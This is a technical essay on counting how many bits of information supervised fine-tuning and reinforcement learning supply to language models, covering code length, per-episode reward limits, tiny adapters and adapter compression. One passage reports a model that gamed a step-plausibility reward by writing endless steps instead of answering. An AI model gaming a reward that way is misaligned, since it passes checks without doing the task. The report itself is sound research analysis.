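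Uniformly random labels also provide a check on the prequential code length. Blier and Ollivier prove that for n such labels with k possible values, the chance that any given code saves more than 21 bits on n × log2(k) is less than one in a million. If the code length of a thousand fresh coin flips is 700 bits, there is a mistake. The software may be recording each loss after the update instead of before it, or the data may contain duplicate examples.

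### Rare subtasks

The average loss on a broad dataset can hide a large gain on a narrow skill. If 1 percent of the examples concern one subtask, and training cuts the loss on those from 20 bits to 2, the average held-out loss falls by only 0.18 bits, which makes it close to useless for judging that subtask. Donoway and colleagues state more generally that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the inputs improves the average by about π × Δ.

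The problem gets worse when the training and test sets have different mixtures. If a trainer uses 100 chemistry demonstrations with a total code length of 600 bits, and the finished model needs 2 bits for a new chemistry answer, the run has an EDL of 600 − 200 = 400 bits when tested on chemistry. If the tester instead uses a general exam in which 1 percent of the questions are chemistry and the model needs 7 bits for each of the others, the average test loss is 6.95 bits. EDL then drops to 600 − 695 = −95 bits, although the model learned the same chemistry. The test set should therefore match the skill in question. For a mixed dataset, the tester should keep separate totals for each subtask without changing the training order.

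### Learning rate, batches and order

A learning rate that is too low inflates EDL. The model learns little from each example in the first pass, so its loss on later examples is nearly as high as on the first, though it may still reach the same final loss after many more passes. Suppose the losses on the eight short answers are 6, 5.8, 5.6, 5.4, 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 bits. They add up to 42.4 bits, and with the same test loss of 1.0 the EDL is 34.4 instead of 11.8. The data and the final model are the same, but the examples now seem to have taught the model about three times as much. The inflation can grow in proportion to the number of examples, until a skill the model already had looks like one it had to be taught.

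Too high a learning rate can also lengthen the code. A large network that fits its first few examples too closely may predict the next ones worse than guessing would. In one of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 runs, the code length per label was shorter than guessing's after 1,000 images, but the total took 5,000 images to make up for the poor early predictions. Donoway and colleagues describe the effects of learning rates that are too low and too high in different parts of their paper. The learning rate with the shortest code usually lies somewhere in between.

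Small training sets are especially prone to the first problem, because trainers usually go over them many times and a single pass barely changes the model. For a fairer count, the tester scores the first example with the starting model, trains to completion on that example, scores the second, retrains to completion on both, scores the third, and so on. Eight examples need only eight short runs. With larger sets, retraining for every example takes too much compute, so researchers work in blocks, scoring each with a model trained on everything before it. Voita and Titov placed each block boundary at about twice the previous one, from 0.1 percent of the data up to all of it, and Yang and colleagues used 40 growing blocks. They, like Blier and Ollivier, encode the first block by uniform guessing, since their networks start untrained. For fine-tuning, the starting model should encode the first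 block, because the count is relative to that model's knowledge.

A tester can also try several learning rates and keep the shortest code length. Bob can use one recipe to decode the answers and then start again with a different recipe to train the final model, so every recipe that works gives a valid upper limit on what the answers supplied. Telling him which of 16 recipes to use takes 4 bits, which matters when the total is 19.8 bits but hardly matters when it is 3,780.

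Batching has a similar effect to a low learning rate. Examples in the same batch are all encoded with the same version of the model, so none of them can shorten the encoding of the others. If all eight short answers go into one batch, each takes about 6 bits and the EDL becomes 48 − 8 = 40, the largest value possible for that improvement. The message protocol still works, since Alice can send a whole batch before the two of them update, but the count depends more on the batch size than on the examples. For a small set, a batch size of one is the safest choice.

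Donoway and colleagues prove that when examples are drawn at random, their order does not affect the average code length, though it does affect the code length in any single run. They suggest using the same order in comparisons or averaging over several orders. Sorting a set from easy to hard breaks the assumption of random draws, which is one reason for the shuffle in step 1.

The average test loss has some error, which the formula multiplies by n, the number of training examples. If the losses on long answers vary by about 50 bits from one to the next, the average over 100 test examples has an error of about 5 bits. That changes EDL by about 40 bits for eight training examples, a small part of the 1,380-bit estimate, but by about 5,000 bits for 1,000 training examples. The test set should be at least as large as the training set, and for small sets Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting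 a range as well as the estimate.

Their framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they leave reinforcement learning and training on human preferences to later work. The sum in step 3 needs answers that someone else supplied, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own.

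## Counting the bits in reinforcement learning

Alice and Bob can adapt their protocol to reinforcement learning, where Alice doesn't have to send any answers. If they agree on a random seed, Bob's copy of the model generates exactly the same attempts at the same problems as Alice's, so he needs only the checker's results. Alice sends him one per episode, pass or fail. They each train their copy on the episode, and at the end Bob has the trained model.

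The verdicts are therefore the only outside information the run adds for someone who already has the starting model, the problems and the recipe. Outside information means bits that come from supplied data, answers or rewards rather than from the model's own computation. Each verdict carries at most one bit on average, so a run of a million episodes supplies at most about a million bits.

### Why one episode brings at most one bit

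Let S stand for something the answer key contains and the model lacks, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The model writes an attempt τ, the checker returns a reward r of 1 or 0, and the training procedure computes a weight update g from the two. Given the current model,

I(g; S) ≤ I(τ, r; S) = I(τ; S) + I(r; S | τ) = I(r; S | τ) ≤ H(r) ≤ 1 bit.

The first inequality holds because the update is computed from the attempt and the reward, so it cannot contain more information about S than they do. The term I(τ; S) is zero because the model writes its attempt without seeing the answer key. Any information about the answer already in the model counts as the receiver's. Only the reward adds information about S, and because it is a yes/no outcome, it adds at most one bit.

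Thinking Machines gives a version of this proof for policy gradient methods, which most language-model training uses. These methods compute a direction in weight space from the attempt alone, then multiply it by the advantage, a number that measures how much better than expected the attempt went. The reward enters only through the advantage, so if the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log2(B) bits about the task. With an algorithm that also trains the model to predict how its environment will respond, the model could learn much more from each attempt, and Thinking Machines says the one-bit claim may not apply.

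The proof also fails when outside text enters the episode. Suppose the model can search a technical manual while it works. Bob's copy does not contain the manual, so he cannot reproduce the episode unless Alice sends him the passages that the search returned. If those passages run to 5,000 tokens at 1 bit each, they add 5,000 bits to the episode on top of the verdict. Trainers commonly leave such text out of the loss, but a cautious count still includes everything the model read, because rewarding a program that copies a function name from the manual makes that name more likely.

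### Pass rates

The average information in a pass/fail reward depends on the pass rate p:

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)).

It reaches 1 bit only at a pass rate of 50 percent. A demonstration of the right answer carries that answer's surprisal, log2(1/p).

| Probability of the right answer | Average bits from a pass/fail reward | Bits from a demonstration of the answer |
|---|---|---|
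| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

Above 50 percent, the same formulas seem to favor the reward, but only because they compare an average with a single case. At 90 percent they give 0.47 bits for the reward, averaged over the times the model is right and wrong, and 0.15 for the demonstration, counting only the case in which the model's favorite answer is right. For a fair comparison, suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. On average, trying the favorite and learning whether it passed gives 0.88 bits, while seeing the right answer gives 1.36, because it also identifies the right option when the favorite fails.

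The number of bits in the rewards depends on the pass rate for each problem. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest, its overall pass rate is 50 percent, but a receiver who knows which half is which learns nothing from the rewards. Using the overall rate can only overestimate the number of bits, so it gives an upper bound. If k of n episodes passed, Alice can send all the verdicts in n × H(k/n) bits, plus log2(n + 1) bits to state k.

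Some skills are almost impossible to teach this way because the model passes too rarely. Five thousand demonstrations, one for each word, can supply the whole 65,000-bit French vocabulary. A model that knows no French and learns only whether each guess was right must choose among 8,000 candidates for each word. Even if it never repeats a wrong guess, it needs about 4,000 guesses per word on average, or 20 million episodes in all.

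*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, describes a small test of this in which small neural networks had to memorize one number between 1 and N. With the answer supplied, they needed 2 episodes regardless of N. With a pass/fail reward, they needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500, somewhat more than the 10, 100 and 500 that random guessing would take on average. For N = 100, the gap between the two methods was about 65-fold. The post explains the gap by comparing the 1 bit from a pass/fail reward with the 6.6 bits needed to pick one number out of 100, which would predict a gap of less than sevenfold. Most of the difference arises because a first guess with a 1 percent chance of being right yields only 0.08 bits on average.

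The evidence is weak. The post reports 60 runs and ten repeats of every condition, but three methods at three sizes would need 90 runs. In the same test with language models, only 3 of 120 runs learned the number.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, tested the other end of the curve by pushing pass rates towards 50 percent. They used GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. They discard groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the average. With eight attempts per group, they keep 99 percent of groups at a pass rate of 50 percent, but only 8 percent at a pass rate of 1 percent.

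Zhu and colleagues restarted the model partway through a successful attempt when most attempts in a group failed, and partway through a failed attempt when most passed. On a benchmark of real software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the best score of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in 173 hours instead of 268. In a test on mathematics, helping only the mostly failing groups sped up training by 13 percent, while adjusting both kinds sped it up by 92 percent. That fits a curve that peaks at a pass rate of one half. They did not measure bits, though, and part of the time saved on the software task came from not regenerating the replayed steps.

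### Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each

Thinking Machines used the one-bit estimate in September 2025 to predict how small an adapter reinforcement learning would need. Its run on MATH had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards supplied at most

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits.

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose smallest LoRA adapter has a rank of 1 (rank sets the size of the added matrices) and about 3 million parameters. With almost ten parameters for every bit, this adapter should have more than enough capacity, and it did reach the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, on both MATH and a set of grade-school problems. Thinking Machines chose a Llama model because the obvious alternatives had been pretrained on data that improved their mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning contributed.

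The same calculation applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That gives 5.3 million episodes, and so at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The match at rank 1 supports the estimate only loosely, because the adapter's 3 million parameters would have been enough even if the true count were several times higher than 320,000.

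A tighter limit applies when each problem has a single right answer. Bob already has the 32 attempts, and suppose that they end in M different final answers. Alice does not need to send 32 verdicts. She names the final answer that is right, or says that none is, and Bob can mark every attempt himself. That is one of M + 1 messages, so

bits per problem ≤ log2(M + 1) ≤ log2(K + 1)

for K attempts. Thirty-two attempts give at most log2(33) ≈ 5 bits, and the MATH run at most about 50,000. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 332,800 groups of 16 attempts would give at most 1.4 million bits if every question had one right answer.

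The 5-bit limit is generous because reaching it requires 32 different final answers, each equally likely to be correct, and an equal chance that all of them are wrong. If the attempts end in only two different answers, the limit is log2(3) ≈ 1.6 bits. At pass rates below about 2 percent, 32 × H(p) is less than 5 bits, so it becomes the tighter limit.

The group limit counts the information the rewards give a receiver who already has the starting model, the problems and the attempts. It leaves out any information in the problems, in the trainer's choice of them, or in what the model produced while working. For example, a 5-bit message can mark a 3,000-token solution as correct, and training then reinforces all 3,000 tokens, which the model wrote without help. The limit therefore doesn't measure how much skill a model can gain from its own work.

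The limit does not hold for programs that a checker judges by running tests. Many different programs can pass, so knowing that one passed does not show whether the others would, and the count goes back to one bit per episode. Repeating a problem can raise the total only up to a point. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the rewards on that problem can provide at most 10 bits about the answer, however many times the trainer repeats the problem.

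The choice between the two limits can change the conclusion about whether a run could have taught a skill. A run could have supplied the 65,000-bit French vocabulary with 320,000 bits but not with 50,000.

### Bits per token

In October 2025 Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, divided the number of bits available in an episode by the episode's length. He estimates that a model can get about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens that ends in one verdict provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on long tasks, he guesses that an episode lasts a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

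Ord warns that these numbers are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less under either method. Partial credit raises the ceiling for reinforcement learning, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. He adds that the bits differ in value, since success or failure at a task nearly always matters to that task, while much of what pretraining supplies is the exact wording of hasty internet comments. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count and bases its explanation of reinforcement learning's success on this difference.

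Ord's ratio measures how efficiently training supplies information, but episode length does not affect the limit on how much a finished run could have taught, because 5.3 million verdicts carry at most 5.3 million bits.

### The dispute over one bit

The estimate set off an argument among researchers online in autumn 2025. One objection was that the update from a single episode must carry more than one bit, because it changes millions or billions of weights and is more complicated after a long attempt than a short one. It carries no more than one bit because Bob can compute both possible updates by himself, one for a pass and one for a failure, before Alice's verdict arrives. He needs the verdict only to know which one to apply.

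Another objection was that a rare success is a large surprise. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the reward for that attempt carries 20 bits. This is correct. The limit of one bit per episode applies to the average, so a single episode can exceed it, as a single rare label can. But the model fails about a million times for each success, and those failures together carry about 1.4 bits. The million episodes therefore carry about 21 bits in total, or 0.00002 bits each.

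The same reasoning applies when trainers sample many attempts from a model, keep those that pass, and use them as demonstrations for the same model. The training log might show a surprisal of 3,000 bits for one such solution, most of it from wording. Bob's copy of the model can generate the solution, so he needs only the position of the first attempt that passed, which takes about 8 bits on average at a pass rate of 1 percent. For such demonstrations, the total from the training log can therefore overstate the outside information by a factor of hundreds.

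The critics had a stronger argument about richer feedback. The one-bit limit comes from the trainer's choice to give a single pass/fail reward at the end of each episode. A score with eight levels can carry up to 3 bits, pass/fail judgments on each of 40 reasoning steps can carry up to 40 bits, and judgments on each of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 1,000 bits. Thinking Machines agrees that one bit per episode is not a fundamental property of reinforcement learning.

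### Feedback on every token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* tests feedback at the dense end of this range. A student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model computes how probable it would have found each token in the same place. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability),

so a token that the teacher would hardly ever have written gets a large penalty. One illustration uses a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treats as plain arithmetic. The penalties fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost none, because it follows predictably from what came before. A pass/fail reward would have reported only that the attempt failed.

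Distillation is much faster than reinforcement learning. In one experiment the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with pass/fail rewards, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy caught up in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. They also cite figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. After the same initial training, reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time to reach 67.6 percent on a mathematics competition, while distillation reached 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Thinking Machines Lab's replication of that recipe as independent confirmation.

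The two experiments differ in how much outside information the teacher could supply. In the first, the teacher was the starting model plus whatever it gained from pass/fail rewards. Bob could have built that teacher himself from the verdicts, so distilling it was faster but supplied no more outside information than the verdicts did, however many numbers the teacher provided. A teacher with different pretraining has no such limit, because its judgments can convey knowledge that the student never had. A tester who hears only that a model went through "reinforcement learning" should therefore ask whether another model graded its tokens.

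Thinking Machines Lab also distilled the same teacher using 5,120 graded attempts at a single question, a calculus limit. The student approximately matched the teacher on competition problems. The teacher had been trained on a whole dataset of rewards, and its grades could pass on what it had gained. The student may therefore have lacked the skill before distillation, although the rule of few examples would suggest that it already had it.

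Even dense feedback can't supply a fact that the student would never write, because the teacher grades only the student's own tokens. A low grade indicates only that the student's version was wrong. For that reason, the researchers first gave their students ordinary supervised training on the subject.

More signals per episode do not guarantee more learning. In the number-memorizing test, a reward for getting closer to the target worked far worse than a pass/fail reward. With the closeness reward, learning took 7,004 episodes for N = 10, and at larger sizes the networks did not learn the number within 10,000 episodes.

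*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, found something similar. In 54 runs, the project trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH with a reward for the final answer, for each reasoning step or for each token, and compared five adapter sizes with training all the weights. Accuracy rose from 37.5 percent to about 52 percent with the final-answer reward and to about 43 percent with per-token grades from a teacher. With the per-step reward, accuracy rose to 48 percent and then collapsed to zero. A second model scored each step for plausibility without seeing the correct answer, and the student collected reward by writing more and more steps until it no longer gave an answer. The bits in that reward described what the scorer rated as plausible, which was a poor guide to correct mathematics.

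Rank-1 adapters matched full training under all three kinds of feedback. Gernitis concludes that information content does not determine how large an adapter has to be, but the experiment is too weak to support that. Gernitis assumed that denser rewards carried more bits but never measured them, and the densest reward produced a smaller gain. With 1,600 episodes per run, the final-answer reward supplied at most 1,600 bits, which even a small adapter could hold. Each model was tested on only 100 problems, so differences of about five points could be chance.

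### What the model keeps

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured bits, but only those specific to the training examples. They trained the same small adapter on three-digit addition, once on demonstrations and once with GRPO and pass/fail rewards. Both methods went through the same 2,000 sums three times and raised accuracy from 77 percent to about 95. They then measured how many fewer bits the trained model needed to encode the sums it had practiced than to encode comparable new ones, and subtracted the same difference measured in models trained on other sums. Demonstrations left about 193 bits of example-specific information in the adapter, and reinforcement learning left about 57.

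The 57 bits are far below the 48,000 bits that 48,000 verdicts could have carried. Tan and colleagues explain that the figure is above zero because the model already gave the right sum in most attempts, each rewarded attempt contained the whole answer, and training made that answer more likely every time. The one-bit limit restricts how much the model can learn about answers it does not produce, but training can still entrench answers that it produces often.

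They also planted secrets among questions about invented personnel records. Each secret was a random code that appeared only as the correct answer to one question, so a model could not work it out. Models trained on demonstrations stored 5.4 of a two-digit code's 6.6 bits when the code appeared four times in the training set, and 23.8 of an eight-digit code's 26.4 bits when it appeared 16 times. Models trained by reinforcement learning stored none.

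For the eight-digit codes, this follows from the pass rate, since the model never guessed one correctly and so never received a reward. The model made 1,536 attempts at each two-digit code that appeared 64 times, and up to 10 were right. One correct guess identifies a two-digit code, so in those cases the rewards supplied all the information the model needed. Yet its probability of giving the right code rose on average only from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 480. Reinforcement learning can fall far short of its ceiling, at least in this one small model with standard settings.

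Testers can use the secrets to check whether a model learned something from its rewards. If a model can recite an eight-digit code after pass/fail training, but had almost no chance of guessing it, the rewards did not teach it the code. It must have seen the code elsewhere, perhaps in pretraining, in a prompt or in something it read with a tool.

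## Measuring how many bits the changed weights must hold

A planted code shows whether one particular fact got into a model. To limit everything that fine-tuning could have put there, a tester can work on the weights themselves and shrink the change until the gain disappears. Suppose Alice sends Bob neither answers nor verdicts, only the change in the weights. If the change consists of k numbers stored at b bits each, and Bob gets the improved model by adding it to his copy of the starting model, then the improvement takes at most

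k × b + c bits,

where c covers anything else Bob needs in order to rebuild the change, such as which weights it applies to.

This limit holds whatever the training data contained. A trainer may have used a terabyte of demonstrations, but if a 208-bit change to the weights gives the same test score, 208 bits are enough to specify the gain that the score measures. At 13 bits per word, 208 bits can hold 16 entries of a French vocabulary.

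The measured number of bits is only an upper limit. A gain that seems to need a million bits may need far fewer, because the tester may not have found the smallest change that produces it. Suppose one in every thousand random settings of the k numbers would work. If Alice and Bob agreed on a list of random settings beforehand, Alice would only have to send the position of the first one that works, which takes about 11 bits on average.

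Some researchers look for small changes by letting training alter only a few numbers from the start. Others train an ordinary adapter and compress it afterwards.

### A few random parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how much performance improves when fine-tuning can change only a small random selection of a model's parameters. It reports the improvement as a share of the performance gap between the pretrained model and one whose weights were all trained. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 percent of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent.

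At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits. Because the parameters are selected at random, Bob can reproduce the selection from a shared random seed, and the message doesn't have to list them. If the trainer had searched for the 100 best parameters in a model of 8 billion, identifying them would have taken about 2,800 bits, more than their values take.

The 50 percent figure is the best case, and half of a performance gap can come from simply giving answers in the expected format. The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence of a latent skill because ten thousand parameters at 16 bits take 160,000 bits. That is more than the 65,000-bit French vocabulary, so a change of that size could have held newly taught material.

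The share of the gap recovered fits a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The researchers found this across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families. They think of each trained parameter as helping to encode which of the model's existing knowledge to use, and suggest that the relationship may help to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it.

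### Thirteen numbers

The rank-1 adapters that matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' experiments still had about 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can create adapters with as few as one parameter.

The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits any weight matrix W into directions ranked by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest directions (two per matrix in the main experiments) and changes how they combine:

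W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V hold the strongest directions of W and their strengths. P₁ to Pᵤ are small random matrices that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Different weight matrices can share the same numbers, so 13 numbers can change all 196 matrices that the method adapts in Qwen2.5-7B. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

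Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They used either demonstrations or GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

| Trained numbers | Size at 16 bits | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 bits | 95% | 84% |

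Reinforcement learning made three passes through about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for about 90,000 episodes in total. If each problem has one right answer, the rewards from those episodes could have supplied up to about 52,000 bits. The gain to 91 percent needed at most 208 bits. Training a single number raised the score by about 4 points.

The size of the gain is less certain than the size of the update. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76 percent in the text, but a table of later runs lists 88.2 percent under the same model name. The 88.2 figure and the table's scores for full training come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports them for the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B, not the Instruct version. The 76 percent in the text may be a mix-up, because the table gives 76.0 percent as the starting score of a smaller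 model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The 13 numbers raise the score by 15 points from 76 percent, but by only about 3 points from 88.2.

Test conditions alone can produce a difference of that size. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) tested the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits and their own evaluation setup. They got 77.6 percent, while Zeng and colleagues got 88.2 percent. If the prompt and the limit on answer length can move a score by ten points, a 208-bit change that affects only how the model sets out its work might do the same. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already store the knowledge it needs, so that only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

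They also trained on harder competition problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 50.1 percent with 13 numbers, 53.2 percent with 196 and 55.2 percent with full training, compared with a baseline of 40.3 percent. So 196 numbers, or about 3,100 bits, recover 87 percent of the gain. That share is approximate because the baseline and full-training scores come from Zeng and colleagues' runs on the pretrained model.

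The number of values that must be trained depends heavily on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and with fewer than five, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models reached 95 percent of their best score with fewer trained numbers than smaller ones. All of these experiments used mathematics problems, and the results may differ in other subjects.

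### What Bob has to know already

To use the 13 numbers, Bob also needs the directions and random matrices they multiply. He can compute the directions from his copy of the starting model and draw the matrices from a shared seed, so neither adds to the message. The limit would fail if these fixed parts contained information about the task. For example, someone could train a model on word problems, build the fixed matrices from the result, and then "teach" the skill with a single number that switches it on. The bit count would then have to include the matrices.

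Any choice the trainer makes after seeing results adds bits, as with the choice of recipe for demonstrations. Morris and colleagues kept the best of seven learning rates at each update size, which adds log2(7) ≈ 2.8 bits. Keeping the best of 1,000 random seeds would add about 10 bits, which is a lot when the update is a single 16-bit number.

*How Low Can You Go* (2026) repeats the TinyLoRA experiment with adapters of one trained number to tens of millions, and replaces the search over learning rates with a rule fixed in advance. The usual optimizer moves each trained number by about the learning rate at every step, so the change in the model's weights grows with the square root of how many numbers there are. At the same learning rate, an adapter with 100 numbers changes the weights ten times as fast as an adapter with one. The rule adjusts the learning rate so that adapters of every size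 change the weights at the same speed.

Each seed and size also gives the adapter a different random set of possible changes, so an adapter with two numbers cannot make all the changes that an adapter with one can. A curve of score against size therefore partly reflects chance, and a failure at one size may be weak evidence of how many bits the skill needs.

### Too small to memorize

A small update that works also shows that the model did not simply memorize the training problems. If each answer is a whole number below 1,000, then 7,500 answers contain about 75,000 bits, and 208 bits could hold only about 20 of them. Learning theory turns this into a guarantee. If the trainer fixes the way of encoding updates before seeing the data, and the update takes K bits, then with 95 percent confidence the pass rate on new problems falls below the pass rate on the n training problems by no more than

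√((K × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)).

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the margin is about 10 percentage points. It grows with the size of the update. At about 21,600 bits, or 1,350 numbers at 16 bits each, it reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. Ordinary adapters are far larger, so *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA updates to obtain more refined guarantees.

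### Fewer bits supplied, better used

Morris and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes "fundamentally more information-dense updates" than training on demonstrations does. They mean that it improves the score more for an update of a given size. In their experiment, both kinds of training could store 208 bits in the update, and reinforcement learning raised the score by 15 points while demonstrations raised it by 7. This is consistent with reinforcement learning supplying far fewer bits to the model during training.

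Morris and colleagues explain the difference by what each training method has to store. Nothing in a demonstration marks which tokens matter for solving the problem, so training fits the few available parameters to the wording as well as the solution method. In reinforcement learning, features of the wording unrelated to success appear in both passes and failures, so their effects cancel out over many attempts, while the effects of helpful features add up.

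The scores alone do not prove this hypothesis. Tan and colleagues found more example-specific information in adapters trained on demonstrations, which also supports it. Morris and colleagues note that the result might change if the model itself wrote the demonstrations, since it would then have less unfamiliar wording to learn.

The number of bits needed to specify a gain depends on the gain and the starting model, not on how a trainer produced it. If reinforcement learning finds a 208-bit change that brings a model to 91 percent, then 208 bits are enough for that model to reach that score, even if another trainer got there with demonstrations and a million-parameter adapter. A tester who wants to know how much a set of demonstrations had to teach can therefore use reinforcement learning to look for a smaller change with the same score. The size of that change is an upper limit on the bits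 needed for the score, but not for anything else the demonstrations taught, such as secret codes that the model would never have guessed.

### Compressing a trained adapter

Training with very few numbers requires the tester to run the training again. David and colleagues start instead from a finished adapter. They store its values at lower and lower precision and, below one bit per value, remove parts of it altogether. Each compressed version goes to disk as a file with everything needed to decode it, and they then load it back into the starting model and test it there. If L₀ is the starting model's loss on held-out examples, L the loss with the full adapter and Lᵣ the loss with an adapter compressed to r bits per value, then

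retained gain = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L).

If fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.6 and the compressed adapter has a loss of 0.64, the retained gain is 0.36/0.4 = 90 percent. The behavioral rate, R\*, is the smallest r that keeps the retained gain at least at a chosen level, usually 90 percent.

For the same mathematics data, the behavioral rate was 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative with extra mathematical pretraining. Their rank-16 adapters have about 40 million values, so these rates amount to files of about 17 million bits (2 megabytes) and 42 million bits (5 megabytes). The ranking of datasets by rate can also change with the starting model. Tagging items in financial reports had the lowest rate of three tasks on six of the seven starting models tested, but mathematics had a lower rate on Qwen2.5-7B.

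The 17 million bits are about 80,000 times TinyLoRA's 208 bits, though both experiments used school mathematics and Qwen models of the same size. Part of the difference is that the larger figure preserves the loss, which depends on the wording of the solutions, whereas TinyLoRA's preserves a GSM8K score, which depends only on the final answers. The method that gave 17 million bits also starts with 40 million values, and even an adapter cut down to one direction per matrix and one bit per value takes up 0.4 megabytes, or 3.2 million bits. A behavioral rate in the millions of bits therefore does not show that the training taught the model millions of bits.

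The choice of compression method changes the result too. On Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score by 61.5 points, different methods kept very different shares of that gain:

| Compression method | Bits per value | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, minimizing numerical error, may drop rows | 0.98 | 3% |
| Uniform, one bit | 1.02 | 86% |
| Mixed precision (LoRAQuant) | 1.59 | 95% |
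| Uniform, two bits | 1.97 | 99% |

The adaptive method reproduced the adapter's numbers slightly more accurately than the uniform one-bit method, but it lost nearly all of the gain because it saved space by deleting rows with small values that were important to the model's behavior. Someone who tested only the adaptive method near one bit per value would have greatly overestimated how many bits the gain needs.

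David and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew how much information the data contained. They taught a model which of 16 labels went with each of 128 items. Each independently drawn label carries 4 bits, and by letting items share labels according to a rule, they could set the total anywhere from 4 to 512 bits. A prequential code length ranked the datasets correctly and came within a factor of 1.1 to 3.5 of the true amount. The behavioral rate did not rank them correctly. The code length is the better measure of how much a dataset taught, and the compressed file's size gives only an upper limit.

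The rate tracks how far the change can shrink before the gain is lost. Storing an adapter at one bit per value weakens it to a fraction γ of its original strength. David and colleagues scale the uncompressed change down to find α, the smallest strength that keeps 90 percent of the gain, and estimate the rate as α/γ. If a change still works at 0.3 of its strength and one-bit storage leaves 0.5, the estimate is 0.6 bits per value. On 42 adapters the typical error was 0.068 bits per value, but they devised the formula after measuring the true rates. An adapter can thus have a low rate because training changed the weights more than necessary, which has little to do with how much the model knew beforehand.

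Compressing an adapter sometimes even improves the model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on solutions whose reasoning belonged to other problems lowered its GSM8K score from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. Compressing the adapter raised the score to 82.9 percent, higher than before fine-tuning. The strongest directions in the adapter did most of the harm, and compression weakened them. Testers should therefore score the smaller versions of a change even when the full version makes the model worse.

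### How much an adapter can hold

A 208-bit file can hold at most 208 bits, but training may store far fewer. Tan and colleagues measured how much information training can put into an adapter, using sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so any bits the trained model saves when it encodes a sequence must come from storing that sequence. The researchers added sequences until the total number of bits saved stopped rising.

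On a small model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5. At that rate, the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could hold at least 6 million bits, more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received from its 5.3 million training episodes. Adapters can still run out of capacity when trained on demonstrations. In supervised runs at Thinking Machines, the loss of low-rank adapters stopped falling as fast as that of higher-rank ones after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

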